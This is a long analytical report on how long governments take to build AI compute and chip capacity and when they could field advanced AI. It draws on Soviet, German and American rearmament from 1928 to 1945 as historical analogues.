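# How Long State-Directed Buildup of Compute and Chip Capacity Takes, and When Governments Could Field Advanced AI

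## What is being dated, and what an AI buildup consists of

A state-directed compute buildup is a government's effort to secure the computing power, or "compute", needed to train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. A government can take over existing machines, buy and build more, or found its own chip industry. Depending on the choice, the work takes anywhere from months to decades. Planners want to use these timelines to estimate when a given government could have advanced AI in military use.

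There is no single date, because "have" can mean at least four things, and each happens at its own time.

1. The government gets access to a frontier model, meaning a model at or near the highest capability that anyone has reached at that date.
2. It controls enough compute to train such a model.
3. It can run one at scale on secure networks, the closed systems that hold its classified data.
4. Its forces use one in operations. Putting a system into regular use by military or intelligence units is called fielding, and it is a different matter from owning or testing the system.

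These events need not come in that order. A small ally of the United States could field a frontier model without owning the compute to train one. But a state that foreign suppliers refuse to serve must be able to train a model before it can field one, unless it steals a model or downloads one that the developer has published. The commentator thezvi points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in civilian forecasting, too, people who disagree about AI timelines are often talking about different milestones.

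### What counts as advanced

"Advanced" also needs a definition. It is safer to define it by what a system can do than by the computing power used to train it, because compute thresholds age quickly. The first model known to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI, to take more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch projects about thirty such models by the start of 2027.

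*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a tracker kept by the nonprofit evaluator METR, provides a convenient reference point. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the model works, since the model usually finishes much faster than the person did.

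METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new measurements using tasks that take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That evidence is second-hand, but it is good enough to set a marker. Here, a system counts as advanced if it completes, half the time, well-specified software tasks that take a skilled person a working week. American companies had advanced AI by that standard in late 2026, so for the United States we only need to date the government's own steps.

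The date depends on the standard chosen. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, or about a year. Setting the standard at a working year instead of a working week moves the date back by about 20 months, provided the trend holds.

Requiring success in real work may push the date back further. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The task length at which agents succeed half the time is therefore a few hours at most for OpenAI's in-house work, compared with about forty hours for METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the critic Naam requires 80% success and estimates a task length of about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment in the models' favor, and nine for Google.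 Estimates that extend METR's trend are 33 and 41 times higher. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and an insider can be several times faster. Naam's more serious criticism is that AI performance is improving much more slowly on real work than on the benchmark. If he is right, the conversion from task length to months fails for anything messier than METR's tasks.

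The measurements themselves carry a smaller error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the human timings and found that the doubling time barely changed. However, a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, or a bit over four months of progress at the current pace. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that equal multiples can differ in difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

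For military purposes, the choice of tasks probably matters more than any of this. METR's older suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, so the closest military match is cyber operations. Intelligence assessment and campaign planning require judgment that can't be scored automatically, and models do worse on tasks of that kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a new METR test in which models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

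It also matters whether the target is fixed. The working-week standard is, but a government that wants to match the frontier has a target that moves while it builds. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the frontier by late November 2026 meant GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, and those names will soon be out of date.

### From chip design to a running model

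Nvidia, the American company whose processors dominate the field, designs its AI chips but has other companies make them, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan. The chips are made in factories called fabs, on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Machines add, pattern and etch layer after layer on each wafer, a process that takes months.

Lithography machines print a chip's circuits with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. Export controls keep them out of China, which is trying to develop its own. The usual measure of a fab's capacity is wafer starts per month, the number of wafers that begin processing each month. Some chips on every wafer fail. The share that work, called the yield, can be very low in a new fab.

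A processor also needs data fast enough to avoid sitting idle. High-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips right beside the processor, supplies that data. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American firm Micron make nearly all of this memory. Packaging then joins the processor and memory on a common base, with connections so fine that it requires its own specialized plants. A country with a working fab still needs a source of both memory and packaging to produce AI chips.

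Finished chips go into servers, typically eight to a machine, and servers go into a data center, a building with the cooling, networking and electrical supply to run them. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its database of models, calculates the power needed per chip by multiplying the 700 watts of Nvidia's H100 by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other overhead. The result is nearly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, or about 138 megawatts for 100,000 chips.

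Only then can a training run start. Thousands of linked chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model's internal numbers using a vast body of data. Running the trained model also takes compute, and the amount grows with more users and longer tasks. If a ministry trains one model and wants a hundred thousand analysts and officers to use it all day, running it may take more chips than training it did.

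Some of these steps can overlap. For example, a state can build a power station while a fab processes wafers. Other steps must happen in sequence, and the longest such sequence, called the critical path, sets the earliest finishing date. Spending money on steps outside the critical path does not bring that date forward.

### The arithmetic of a training run

A training run's total is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP) and a machine's speed in FLOP per second. The basic formula has four factors:

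training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. They spend much of their time waiting for data, from memory or from one another, and Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. Take 100,000 H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40% utilization for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

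100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

That is close to the estimate of 4 × 10^26 for Grok-3, which xAI trained on Colossus, a cluster of about this size. Because states and companies own a mixture of chips, analysts measure their combined capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it.

More of one factor can make up for less of another, within limits. With 10,000 chips instead of 100,000, the same run would take 1,000 days. In Epoch AI's data on past models, training compute grew by a factor of about 4.2 a year, as chips became faster (1.4 times a year), clusters larger (1.7) and runs longer (1.5). At that rate, the largest runs would use about fifty times as much compute by the time the small cluster finished.

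The formula's accuracy depends on its inputs, which matters when the cluster belongs to a secretive rival. Epoch considers the result accurate to within a factor of three if only utilization is guessed. If the chips and training time must also be guessed, as with GPT-4, the margin of error is typically a factor of about thirty in either direction.

### Three routes to capacity

The quickest way for a state to get compute is to take over existing machines by contract, legal order or seizure. The machines are already running, so the state skips every step from chip design to power supply. It can get only the compute that exists within its reach.

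Buying chips and building data centers adds capacity. Epoch AI estimates that renting chips takes almost no time, buying tens of thousands of them takes about half a year, and building a data center for them takes one to two years. A very large data center with its own power plant takes two to three years. These times hold only if someone is willing to sell the chips.

To create a domestic chip industry, a state must reproduce the supply chain. Epoch estimates that a new leading-edge fab takes four to five years, but that applies to a builder who can order the equipment from ASML and its peers. A state that cannot must first develop the tools, and perhaps the memory and packaging too, which takes decades.

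Real plans combine these routes. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) imagine the US government pooling the AI chips that American companies already own with those they were on course to buy. The total is about 27 million H100-equivalents, enough for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP or somewhat more by the end of 2027, roughly 500 times the compute used for Grok-3. They estimate that pooling alone would multiply the compute of the largest project by four or five and bring progress forward by about a year. They assume ample money and political support, spending that starts in 2025, and a steady supply of chips, though they acknowledge that a war over Taiwan could interrupt that supply.

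The project's estimated electricity requirement of 7.4 gigawatts may be too low. By comparison, 27 million actual H100s would draw about 37 gigawatts. Most of the difference comes from assuming that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, which is reasonable enough, and that utilization is 40%. The estimate appears to reduce power use in proportion to utilization. If so, it is too low, because a chip running at 40% of its peak speed still draws much more than 40% of its peak power. Without that reduction, the project would need about 18 gigawatts.

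### Where the clock starts and stops

Three dates matter for any of these projects, as they do for a weapons program: the firm decision to build, the first output, and output at the planned volume. Lead time is the period from the decision to usable output, and the ramp is the period from first output to planned volume. For a data center, the three dates are when it is ordered, when the first hall enters service, and when it reaches full load.

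People who quote a duration often don't say which dates they used, or they mix them. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem in its own estimates for fabs, which start when investors can credibly signal that they will pay and end somewhere between the first chips and full production. A hypothetical plant shows how much the choice of dates can matter.

| Date | Event at the invented plant |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | The government signs the funding order |
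| July 2027 | Builders break ground |
| July 2029 | The first working chips come out |
| January 2032 | The plant reaches 20,000 wafer starts per month at its planned yield |

The same chip plant can accurately be said to have taken two years (from ground-breaking to first chips), two and a half years (from decision to first chips), or five years (from decision to planned volume). An analyst who predicts a new project's duration from a set of past projects, called a reference class, and takes each duration as published will be averaging different quantities.

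Suppose each wafer has room for 60 large AI chips. In July 2029 the plant starts 500 wafers a month and 30% of the chips work, which gives 9,000 working chips a month. In January 2032 it starts 20,000 wafers a month and 80% of the chips work, which gives 960,000. A cluster of 100,000 chips would take eleven months to make at the first rate and about three days at the second. Assuming it can get the memory and packaging, a government that wants one such cluster could have its chips by mid-2030 even if output never grew, but a government that wants millions of chips to run models throughout its armed forces has to wait until production increases.

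## Planned rearmament in the Soviet Union and Germany, 1928–1941

Past military buildups give some idea of how long it takes to reach planned production volumes. The Soviet Union and Nazi Germany both tried to expand arms production on a government timetable in peacetime, and both governments could override consumers and factory managers. The first Soviet five-year plan began in October 1928, and the government ended it early, at the end of 1932. A second plan covered 1933 to 1937. Germany, which was already industrialized, began its Four-Year Plan in 1936 to prepare its economy for a war without imports.

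To rearm, the Soviet Union had to build the steel, chemical and machinery industries that arms production depends on, and convert factories to making weapons. Building the industries took much longer than converting the factories, so separate figures for each are more useful to a forecaster than a single figure for "Soviet rearmament".

### Tank plans on paper, 1929–1931

In January 1929 the Red Army had 90 tanks, most of them obsolete foreign models. Samuelson (1996), in *Soviet Defence Industry Planning*, used archives opened after the Soviet collapse to trace the leadership's response. In July 1929 the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, called for 1,500 front-line tanks and another 3,000 to 4,000 in reserves and further supply. It also ordered faster construction in the industries most important to defense. Stalin later blamed missed targets on Japan's invasion of Manchuria,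 but the invasion came two years after this decision. Stone (2000), in *Hammer and Rifle*, also dates the country's militarization from before the invasion, starting in 1926.

In a decision of December 1929, translated in Tank Archives' *shopping for tanks* (2013), the Soviet leadership noted that the army had only a small tank, the T-18, and that the country had no designs for anything larger. It sent a commission abroad to buy samples and gave the tank-building program until the end of 1932–33.

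A month later Mikhail Tukhachevsky, who commanded the Leningrad military district, proposed a much larger buildup. Soviet newspapers had reported a revised target of 197,000 tractors for 1932/33. Tukhachevsky assumed that industry could make one tank in place of every two tractors, which gave about 100,000 tanks in a year of war. After allowing for heavy losses, he concluded that the army could keep 50,000 in service.

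Tukhachevsky's tractor figure was too high. The plan for 1929/30 was only 17,400 tractors. *Soviet Motor Output*, a 1932 newspaper report that relays figures from the Party newspaper Pravda, says the giant new tractor plants at Stalingrad and Kharkov had together made about 47,000 tractors since they opened. That was less than a quarter of what Tukhachevsky had counted on for a single year.

The army's staff calculated that the army Tukhachevsky proposed would need far more metal and machinery than the country had, and Stalin called the scheme "red militarism". The targets kept rising anyway. Samuelson shows that the number of tanks the military requested for a year of war rose from 1,055 in the 1928 mobilization plan to 20,000 in December 1930, and a later revision doubled that. In May 1931 Tukhachevsky became the deputy defense commissar in charge of armaments.

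These numbers were targets for what industry should be able to produce in wartime. Peacetime production plans were much smaller. The long-term plan called for about 340 tanks in 1929/30, 1,260 in the second year, 2,260 in the third and 2,830 in the fourth, for a total of 6,685.

### The order for 10,000 tanks

On January 19, 1932, the government abandoned those modest numbers and ordered 10,000 tanks within the year. Samuelson could not establish why, but he points out that the order tested the mobilization plans. By that spring, industry was supposed to be ready to build about 20,000 tanks in a year of war, so it should have been able to build 10,000.

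All three vehicles in the program came from foreign designs. The T-26 light tank came from the British firm Vickers, and the T-27 tankette (a very small armored vehicle without a turret) also had a British ancestor. The fast BT tank came from the American designer Walter Christie. Tank Archives (2016) gives the terms of his April 1930 deal: $60,000 for two tanks, $4,000 for spare parts, and $100,000 for patents and a ten-year production license. Christie's company also had to keep the Soviets informed of new designs and host a Soviet engineer at its factory.

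| Vehicle | Ordered, February 1932 | Revised target, October | Assembled in 1932 | Delivered to the army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-26 light tank | 3,000 | 1,600 | 1,409 | 911 |
| BT fast tank | 2,000 | 600 | 600 | 239 |
| T-27 tankette | 5,000 | 2,100 | 1,705 | 1,435 |
| Total | 10,000 | 4,300 | 3,714 | 2,585 |

The army received 26% of the order. The archives that Samuelson used show that shortages of parts and materials held up the rest. By August the T-26 program had 349 of 1,047 planned hulls and 348 of 3,094 planned turrets, partly because the supplier had trouble finding a suitable armor plate. One steelworks delivered 250 of the 1,000 tons of steel required for the BT's tracks. There were too few guns, so mechanics took 340 from old T-18s and mounted them on BTs, which had to go back to the factory in 1933 for the right ones. The Leningrad tank plant relied on about twenty suppliers,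 none of which met its obligations satisfactorily.

Engines were also a problem. According to a 1932 Soviet report translated by Tank Archives (2014), that year's BT tanks depended on Liberty engines bought in the United States, and nobody had yet found an armor that was both strong enough and easy to produce. As a stopgap, the T-26 got thicker plate, which added 800 kilograms to its weight.

At the end of the year, 800 of the assembled tanks had no turret and 290 had no tracks, so more hulls would not have helped. Every tank needs a full set of parts, so the scarcest part limits how many can be completed, and a planner who adds up steel tonnage will overestimate the number of usable tanks.

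Skilled labor was also scarce. The Politburo complained of a lack of trained technical staff, and state planners blamed high labor turnover for some of the shortfall. The leadership made the shortage worse by treating technical failures as sabotage and letting the secret police pursue engineers. In 1932 it warned plant directors that missing the tank target would count as a crime against the government, but the warning did not increase the supply of turrets.

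The Soviet Union did, however, get roughly the number of vehicles set out in its earlier long-term plan, on roughly the planned date. That plan called for about 2,260 tanks in 1931/32, and the army received 2,585 in calendar 1932. Official output from 1930 to 1933 totaled 7,457, compared with the 6,685 planned through September 1933. The program reached these numbers partly by building vehicles that were easier to make. Tankettes made up about one in six vehicles in the plan but more than half of the 1932 deliveries. In early 1933 the army still complained that it had no medium or heavy tanks.

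A forecaster should therefore ask who set a target and when. Discounting every Soviet target by three quarters would have produced a wrong forecast for the plan that engineers had some chance of meeting.

### Converting a factory and building an industry

The BT tank gives a fairly clear measure of how long it took to convert an existing factory. The Soviets bought the license in April 1930 and assigned production to a locomotive works in Kharkov. By the end of 1932, two years and eight months later, the army had 239 of the tanks, many of them with the wrong gun. According to official figures, total tank output rose from 170 in 1930 to 740 in 1931, then to between 3,000 and 3,600 a year from 1932 to 1935. With factories already in place, it took about three years from the decisions of 1929 to reach a steady output of thousands of tanks a year.

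Building the factories took longer. American firms helped. Albert Kahn's architectural firm designed the giant tractor plants that the Soviets had converted to tank production by the start of the Second World War (Melnikova-Raich, 2011). The Soviets ran into trouble where they tried to do without such help. Engineers at a Leningrad plant struggled to mass-produce a copy of Ford's tractor because they had the design but no specifications for the materials in each part. Charles Sorensen of the Ford Motor Company pointed out that nobody can learn those by taking the machine apart (quoted in Melnikova-Raich, 2010).

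Harrison and Davies (1997), in *The Soviet military-economic effort during the second five-year plan (1933-1937)*, built an index of the number of ground and air weapons the armed forces bought, weighted by their 1937 prices. The index quadrupled from 1930 to 1932, nearly doubled over the next five years, and nearly trebled from 1937 to 1940. Over the decade, it rose more than twentyfold. The secret core of the arms industry grew from 45 plants at the end of the 1920s to 183 in December 1936, but had only 218 by 1939. Most of the new plants were therefore added by the end of 1936, and much of the weapons output came later.

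The enormous multiples are also partly due to a low starting point. Popov argues in *Industrialization and the Development of the Military Industry of the USSR* that at the start of the first plan, Soviet arms production was below Italy's in the First World War in everything but tanks.

Output also did not grow steadily. Military priority could redirect resources, but it could not protect the program from a shortage across the whole economy. Agriculture and industry were in crisis by late 1932, and the government cut back even the arms program. According to Harrison and Davies, planners intended in July 1932 to order 3.03 billion rubles of military equipment for 1933, but by December the Politburo had set a ceiling of 1.8 billion. Investment in the arms industries fell by 22% in 1933.

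The setback of 1935, when output of many weapons fell, had a different cause. The government tried to introduce new weapon models and stricter production drawings at the same time. By September, factories had moved only 29 of 139 artillery and ammunition items to the new drawings, and those incompletely. Aircraft plants had delivered 859 of the 1,334 planes due by October, and had finished only one aircraft in total across the three most important new types. Factories that had learned to make one design in quantity had to relearn much of the work for the next.

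The large industrial base did eventually help the Soviet war effort. Harrison (2000) finds that during the Second World War, Soviet industry switched to war production faster than German industry and produced a greater share of its weapons early in the war.

### Germany's Four-Year Plan

Germany started from a much stronger position, with large steel and leading chemical industries, but it was short of raw materials. Adolf Hitler set out his aims in a secret memorandum in August 1936, and in October he put Hermann Göring in charge of the plan, which had a deadline of 1940. The Holocaust Explained lists among its priorities controls on imports and exports, self-sufficiency in the raw materials needed for rearmament, and industrial retraining for workers.

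A shortage of foreign currency constrained German rearmament. Germany had little oil and no natural rubber, and it bought iron ore from Sweden. It paid for these imports with foreign currency earned by exporting manufactured goods. Steel and labor that went into weapons could not go into exports, so rearmament raised the import bill while reducing the exports that paid for it. Making fuel and rubber from German coal would eventually save foreign currency, but building the plants first took steel and workers that the armed forces also needed.

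The historian Evans, in *Autarky*, describes plans for 20,000 combat aircraft, thousands of tanks, six battleships and 250 submarines. Competition for materials was fierce because all of these needed steel to build, and most needed fuel or rubber to operate.

*Results of the Four Year Plan*, from the teaching site History Learning Site, gives oil output as 1.79 million tons in 1936, 2.34 million in 1938 and 6.26 million in 1942, against a target of 13.83 million. These figures combine mineral and synthetic oil, so they are a poor guide to the output of the new synthetic plants alone. A straight line between 1938 and 1942 would put total output in 1940, the plan's final year, at about 4.3 million tons, less than a third of the target.

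Germany had the same difficulty with the iron ore for its steel. Göring wanted to mine more ore at Salzgitter and in Franconia so that Germany would rely less on Sweden. Schools History reports that Salzgitter fell short of its targets and that the Franconian iron and steel works were still unfinished when the war began, nearly three years after Göring took over. Germany could expand arms production in existing plants during those years, but building new heavy industry took longer.

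Military Review's *Results of Germany's four-year plan before the war*, which draws on archive papers, is more favorable. It calls the position in June 1939 very impressive because domestic production by then covered a large share of consumption, especially of petroleum products. Both assessments can be right, because coverage compares output with peacetime use, whereas Göring's target allowed for a long war. The same article's figures show that stockpiles were uneven. Germany had enough aviation gasoline for 16.5 months, but only enough rubber for two months and enough motor gasoline and diesel, which fuel trucks and tanks, for one month.

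Annexation and conquest then supplied some of the raw materials that the plan was meant to produce. Schools History notes that the territories Germany gained before the war were rich in raw materials, which reduced the need to produce them at home. A state that fails to build capacity in time may try to seize it, so an unmet industrial target is weak evidence that the state's military plans will be late.

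| | Soviet tanks | German oil, mineral and synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | July–December 1929 | August–October 1936 |
| First output | 170 tanks in 1930 | Industry already producing 1.79 million tons in 1936 |
| Planned volume | 10,000 in 1932 | 13.83 million tons a year |
| Actual volume | 2,585 delivered in 1932; no more than 3,565 in any year through 1935 | 2.34 million tons in 1938; 6.26 million in 1942 |
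| Share of plan | 26% in 1932; 36% in the best year through 1935 | 17% in 1938; 45% in 1942 |

The two targets are among the most ambitious that either government set, so the bottom row is a poor estimate of the average for state plans.

### How the figures mislead, and how historians correct them

Soviet statistics erred in both directions. The government hid how much it was spending on defense. Harrison and Davies report that the published defense budget for 1933 was 1.42 billion rubles, while the true figure in the archives was 4.30 billion. In January 1935 the Politburo decided to publish larger numbers, partly because it now wanted to look strong, but it still understated the totals. The published and secret figures matched in the 1936 budget.

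The budget figures, however, overstate growth. The defense budget rose by 340% between 1932 and 1937 in current rubles, but much of that increase came from higher prices. Harrison and Davies split the budget into equipment, construction and the upkeep of troops, and adjusted each part separately for inflation. Equipment was the hardest to adjust because new models kept replacing old ones. For equipment growth, their lower limit was the slowest-growing measure, based on counts of weapons and of workers, and their upper limit was unadjusted equipment spending. They concluded that the defense budget grew by between 84% and 147% in real terms.

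Simple counts of weapons are also flawed because they don't reflect differences in performance. The I-5 fighter had a top speed of 286 kilometers per hour and the I-16, which replaced it, could reach 454, but each counts as one aircraft. Counting AI chips without converting them to H100-equivalents has the same flaw.

Factory managers also exaggerated their output. Those at the Leningrad tractor plant claimed two tractors a day, but according to Melnikova-Raich the plant made about twenty a month. Tukhachevsky complained to his minister that such deception was common in industry. The official history of the Second World War may include some of these inflated figures. It gives tank output for 1932 as 3,038, but Samuelson found 2,585 in the army's delivery records. He suspects that the official number includes vehicles finished in early 1933.

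Planned figures can also be mistaken for actual ones. One of Samuelson's tables lists 10,000 tanks, tankettes and armored vehicles in the Red Army in 1933, but the figure comes from a report of June 1932, when the leadership still hoped to build 10,000 that year. Elsewhere he gives 4,700 tanks and 250 armored personnel carriers at the end of the plan. The smaller number fits the production record. The 90 tanks in 1929 plus official output for the next three calendar years come to about 4,000, and the first months of 1933 would account for most of the rest. The same simple check, comparing a reported stock with earlier stock and known deliveries, works just as well for a government's claimed number of AI chips.

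### What carries over to chips

The lesson about bottlenecks applies most directly to AI chips. An AI processor is of little use without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging, just as a tank is of little use without a turret. If a country can make 100,000 processors a month but has memory for only 30,000, it can finish only 30,000. Shortages may limit chip production even more than they limited tank production, since the Soviets could at least put an old gun on a new tank.

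The experience with foreign know-how probably applies to chips as well. The tractor engineers had a design but not the specifications for its materials, and a chip design is even further from a working process. A fab that changes to a new generation of chips may also face a disruption like that of 1935, with low yields again while its staff learn the new process.

Priority over civilian users helps only when the scarce item is already in the country. Both dictatorships could take steel and workers from the rest of the economy, and a government today can take chips, electricity and engineers from private companies. But ordering civilians to go without would not have given Germany natural rubber, and it will not give a state EUV machines if nobody will sell them.

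Tanks are a poor guide to how much delay matters for chips, however, because tank designs aged slowly. The T-26 and BT were still in service when Germany invaded in June 1941. If chips keep getting 1.4 times faster each year, as in Epoch AI's data, and a state took as long to copy one as the Soviets took to get their first 239 BTs, the latest chip would by then be about two and a half times as fast as the copy. Fighter aircraft are a closer match because their designs were replaced more quickly. The I-5 made up most fighter orders in 1933 but none in 1935.

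The Soviets could also buy foreign know-how much more freely than China can now. Before the tank-buying commission left in 1930, the Politburo told its leader not to approach Vickers like a beggar, because ["the buyer is the master on the market"](). Western firms wanted the business, and they sold working samples, licenses and complete factory designs to a government openly hostile to their own. The BT took two years and eight months with willing suppliers, so that figure is closer to a minimum for a state under export controls.

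## American wartime production and the atomic bomb project, 1938–1945

When the United States rearmed, it had most of what the Soviet Union and Germany had lacked: raw materials at home, the world's largest manufacturing industry and territory its enemies could barely reach. Its record is therefore close to an upper bound on how fast a government can expand output, and the large increases still took two to four years.

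### Aircraft output year by year

American factories built 143 military aircraft in January 1939, according to AIA's *Aviation Facts and Figures 1945* (1945), an industry yearbook. On May 16, 1940, as German troops advanced through France, President Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress for the capacity to build at least 50,000 a year. The industry built 450 military aircraft that month. *Arsenal of Democracy* (Hacker, 2025), a history of American mobilization, reports that the military thought the target unachievable and feared it would leave too little for other programs, including the guns, bombs and fuel that the aircraft would need.

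*Aircraft and Equipment*, part of the Army Air Forces' wartime statistics, gives the number of aircraft that the government accepted from factories each year.

| Year | All military aircraft | Heavy and very heavy bombers | Trainers, share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | 61 | 45% |
| 1941 | 19,445 | 319 | 48% |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 2,618 | 37% |
| 1943 | 85,433 | 9,616 | 23% |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 16,334 | 8% |

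Monthly aircraft output first reached an annual rate of 50,000 in August 1942, 27 months after Roosevelt's speech. The first twelve-month period in which factories delivered more than 50,000 aircraft ended in February 1943. Roosevelt had already raised the target after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, calling for 60,000 aircraft in 1942 and 125,000 in 1943. Industry delivered 79% and 68% of those numbers. As with Soviet tanks, whether the program succeeded depends on which target is used.

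The totals also don't reflect how much the mix of aircraft changed. Nearly half of the 1941 aircraft were trainers, which are small and simple. From 1943 to 1944 the total rose by only 12%, but the number of heavy bombers built rose by 70%. Total counts therefore overstate the early growth in production and understate the later growth.

American aircraft output peaked at 9,086 in March 1944 and fell to 6,585 by December. By that spring, factories were building more aircraft than the forces could use, according to *World War II*, a page on the GlobalSecurity website, and the government began to cut back. The peak therefore reflects demand rather than a physical limit on production, and American capacity may have been higher.

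### The head start before Pearl Harbor

Britain and France ordered American aircraft in large numbers before the American military did. In 1938 they bought five times as many as the US government, and they also paid for new engine factories. Hacker notes that American firms took around two years to fill these early orders and had delivered only a fraction of them when Germany invaded France in May 1940. The orders did little for France, but they left the United States with larger plants and more experienced workers when it placed its own orders. From March 1941 the allies competed with the United States for that output through the Lend-Lease program, which supplied them with arms at American expense.

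The Depression had also left many factories and workers idle. It had cut manufacturing output by a third, and on the eve of the war steel mills were producing less than half as much as in 1929. Estimates of unemployment in the spring of 1940 ranged from 8 million to 11.5 million. The government could therefore expand arms production for the first year or two without taking many workers from other industries. A government that wants AI chips has no such reserve if chipmakers are already selling everything they can make.

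Military planners had spent two decades preparing to mobilize industry. A law quoted in *Industrial Mobilization* made the assistant secretary of war responsible for planning how industry would supply a war. Planners assumed that the government would take control of the economy on a single "M-Day" and that mobilization would then take 18 months. Roosevelt set most of the proposed organization aside because the public would not have accepted it in peacetime. Some of the planners' estimates were also far off. Hacker reports that they expected to need 25,000 tons of copper to equip an army of four million for two years, when the real requirement was almost ten million tons.

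The planners' less ambitious work was more useful. Officers surveyed factories and agreed with the owners on what each factory would make in wartime. After 1938 they also placed small "educational orders", which paid firms to learn how to make a weapon before anyone needed it in quantity. During the war, more than 90% of ordnance contracts went to firms that the Army had surveyed. Army officials later estimated that studies of how to produce particular items had saved at least three months, and the gunmaker Winchester thought educational orders had saved it a year on the M1 rifle. Both estimates come from participants in the program, and neither can be checked against what would have happened without it.

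Ammunition production shows most clearly how the time to build a plant differs from the time to reach full output. The Army adopted its munitions program in June 1940 and had 22 new plants under construction by the end of the year. Shell-loading plants took nine months to build on average. At the time of Pearl Harbor, the War Department had finished 57% of its new plant construction. But deliveries of most munitions did not peak until late 1943 and 1944, more than three years after the program began.

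Much of the remaining time went into moving machine tools, training staff and waiting for the Army to decide what it wanted. The acting chief of ordnance complained that the program for most items had changed at least seven times in 15 months. The planners had allowed 18 months, but many items took two to three years to reach full production, according to *How the Arsenal of Democracy Can Get Back On Its Feet* (Hacker, 2025).

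### Willow Run

The Ford Motor Company's bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, is a famous example of American mass production, but it ramped up slowly. In January 1941 Ford executive Charles Sorensen visited Consolidated Aircraft's San Diego factory, where workers built the B-24 heavy bomber largely by hand. He proposed to build it like a car, at a rate of one an hour. Albert Kahn, whose firm had designed the Soviet tractor plants, designed the factory. Builders broke ground in April 1941, and the first bomber built at the plant came off the line 17 months later, in September 1942.

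Willow Run built 24 bombers in 1942, 1,291 in 1943 and 3,991 in 1944, according to official statistics. If the plant worked two nine-hour shifts on 26 days a month, Sorensen's planned rate of one bomber an hour would be 468 a month, or about 5,600 a year. On that basis, the plant reached 23% of the planned rate in 1943 and 71% in 1944. In its best months, in the spring of 1944, it built more than 400 a month, close to the planned rate, three years after ground-breaking.

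The delay had several causes. Consolidated's drawings were not precise enough for mass production, so Ford had to redraw much of the aircraft. Ford then made thousands of special tools, including hard steel dies like those used to stamp car bodies. The dies worked quickly but were slow to make and expensive to alter, and the Army kept asking for changes as reports came back from combat. According to Wanek's *Arsenal in Transition*, car manufacturers also had to adapt to continuous design changes while they scaled up tank production.

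Workers were hard to find and keep because the plant stood in farmland some 30 miles from Detroit, with little housing nearby, and tires and gasoline were rationed. The government didn't open dormitories until 1943. Output improved as the Army agreed to keep the design fixed within each batch and have other centers modify the finished aircraft, and as Ford moved some parts production to plants where workers already lived.

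Ford's inexperience with aircraft was probably not the main cause of Willow Run's slow start. Consolidated opened a new B-24 plant in Fort Worth, Texas, which finished 9 bombers in 1942 and 1,123 in 1943, not far from Ford's numbers. The comparison is imperfect because Fort Worth assembled some of its bombers from kits that Ford supplied. Consolidated's established San Diego factory built 1,123 bombers in 1942, when Ford built 24. In 1944, Willow Run built 63% more than San Diego.

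The heavy tooling that delayed the first bomber also made high volume possible later. A government that needs a small quantity soon should therefore choose a different factory from one that needs a large quantity in three years. An outside analyst can't conclude from low output in a plant's first year that the plant has failed.

### The feasibility dispute

By early 1942 the services, the allies and the shipbuilding program had together ordered more than the American economy could make, so money no longer limited arms production. In January Roosevelt created the War Production Board, a civilian agency. Its chairman, Donald Nelson, set up a small planning committee under the economist Robert Nathan. Simon Kuznets, who had done much to develop the modern measurement of national income, headed the committee's research staff.

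Their method, which *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) describes as an analysis of national output and the labor force, took three steps:

1. Estimate the most that the economy could produce, from the number of people who could work, their hours and their output per hour.
2. Subtract what civilians and the rest of the economy could not do without.
3. Price all the military orders in the same dollars and compare the total with what was left.

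The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) record the first estimates, from February 1942, of how much the country could produce. It could produce $40 billion of munitions and war construction in 1942, out of a national income of $105–110 billion, and $60 billion in 1943, out of about $125 billion. These figures excluded pay and food for the troops. In December 1941, the plans for 1942 had totaled a feasible $35 billion, including the needs of an army of 3.6 million. Two months later they had grown to $47 billion, about 18% above the estimated limit. Nelson decided to try for the higher figure anyway.

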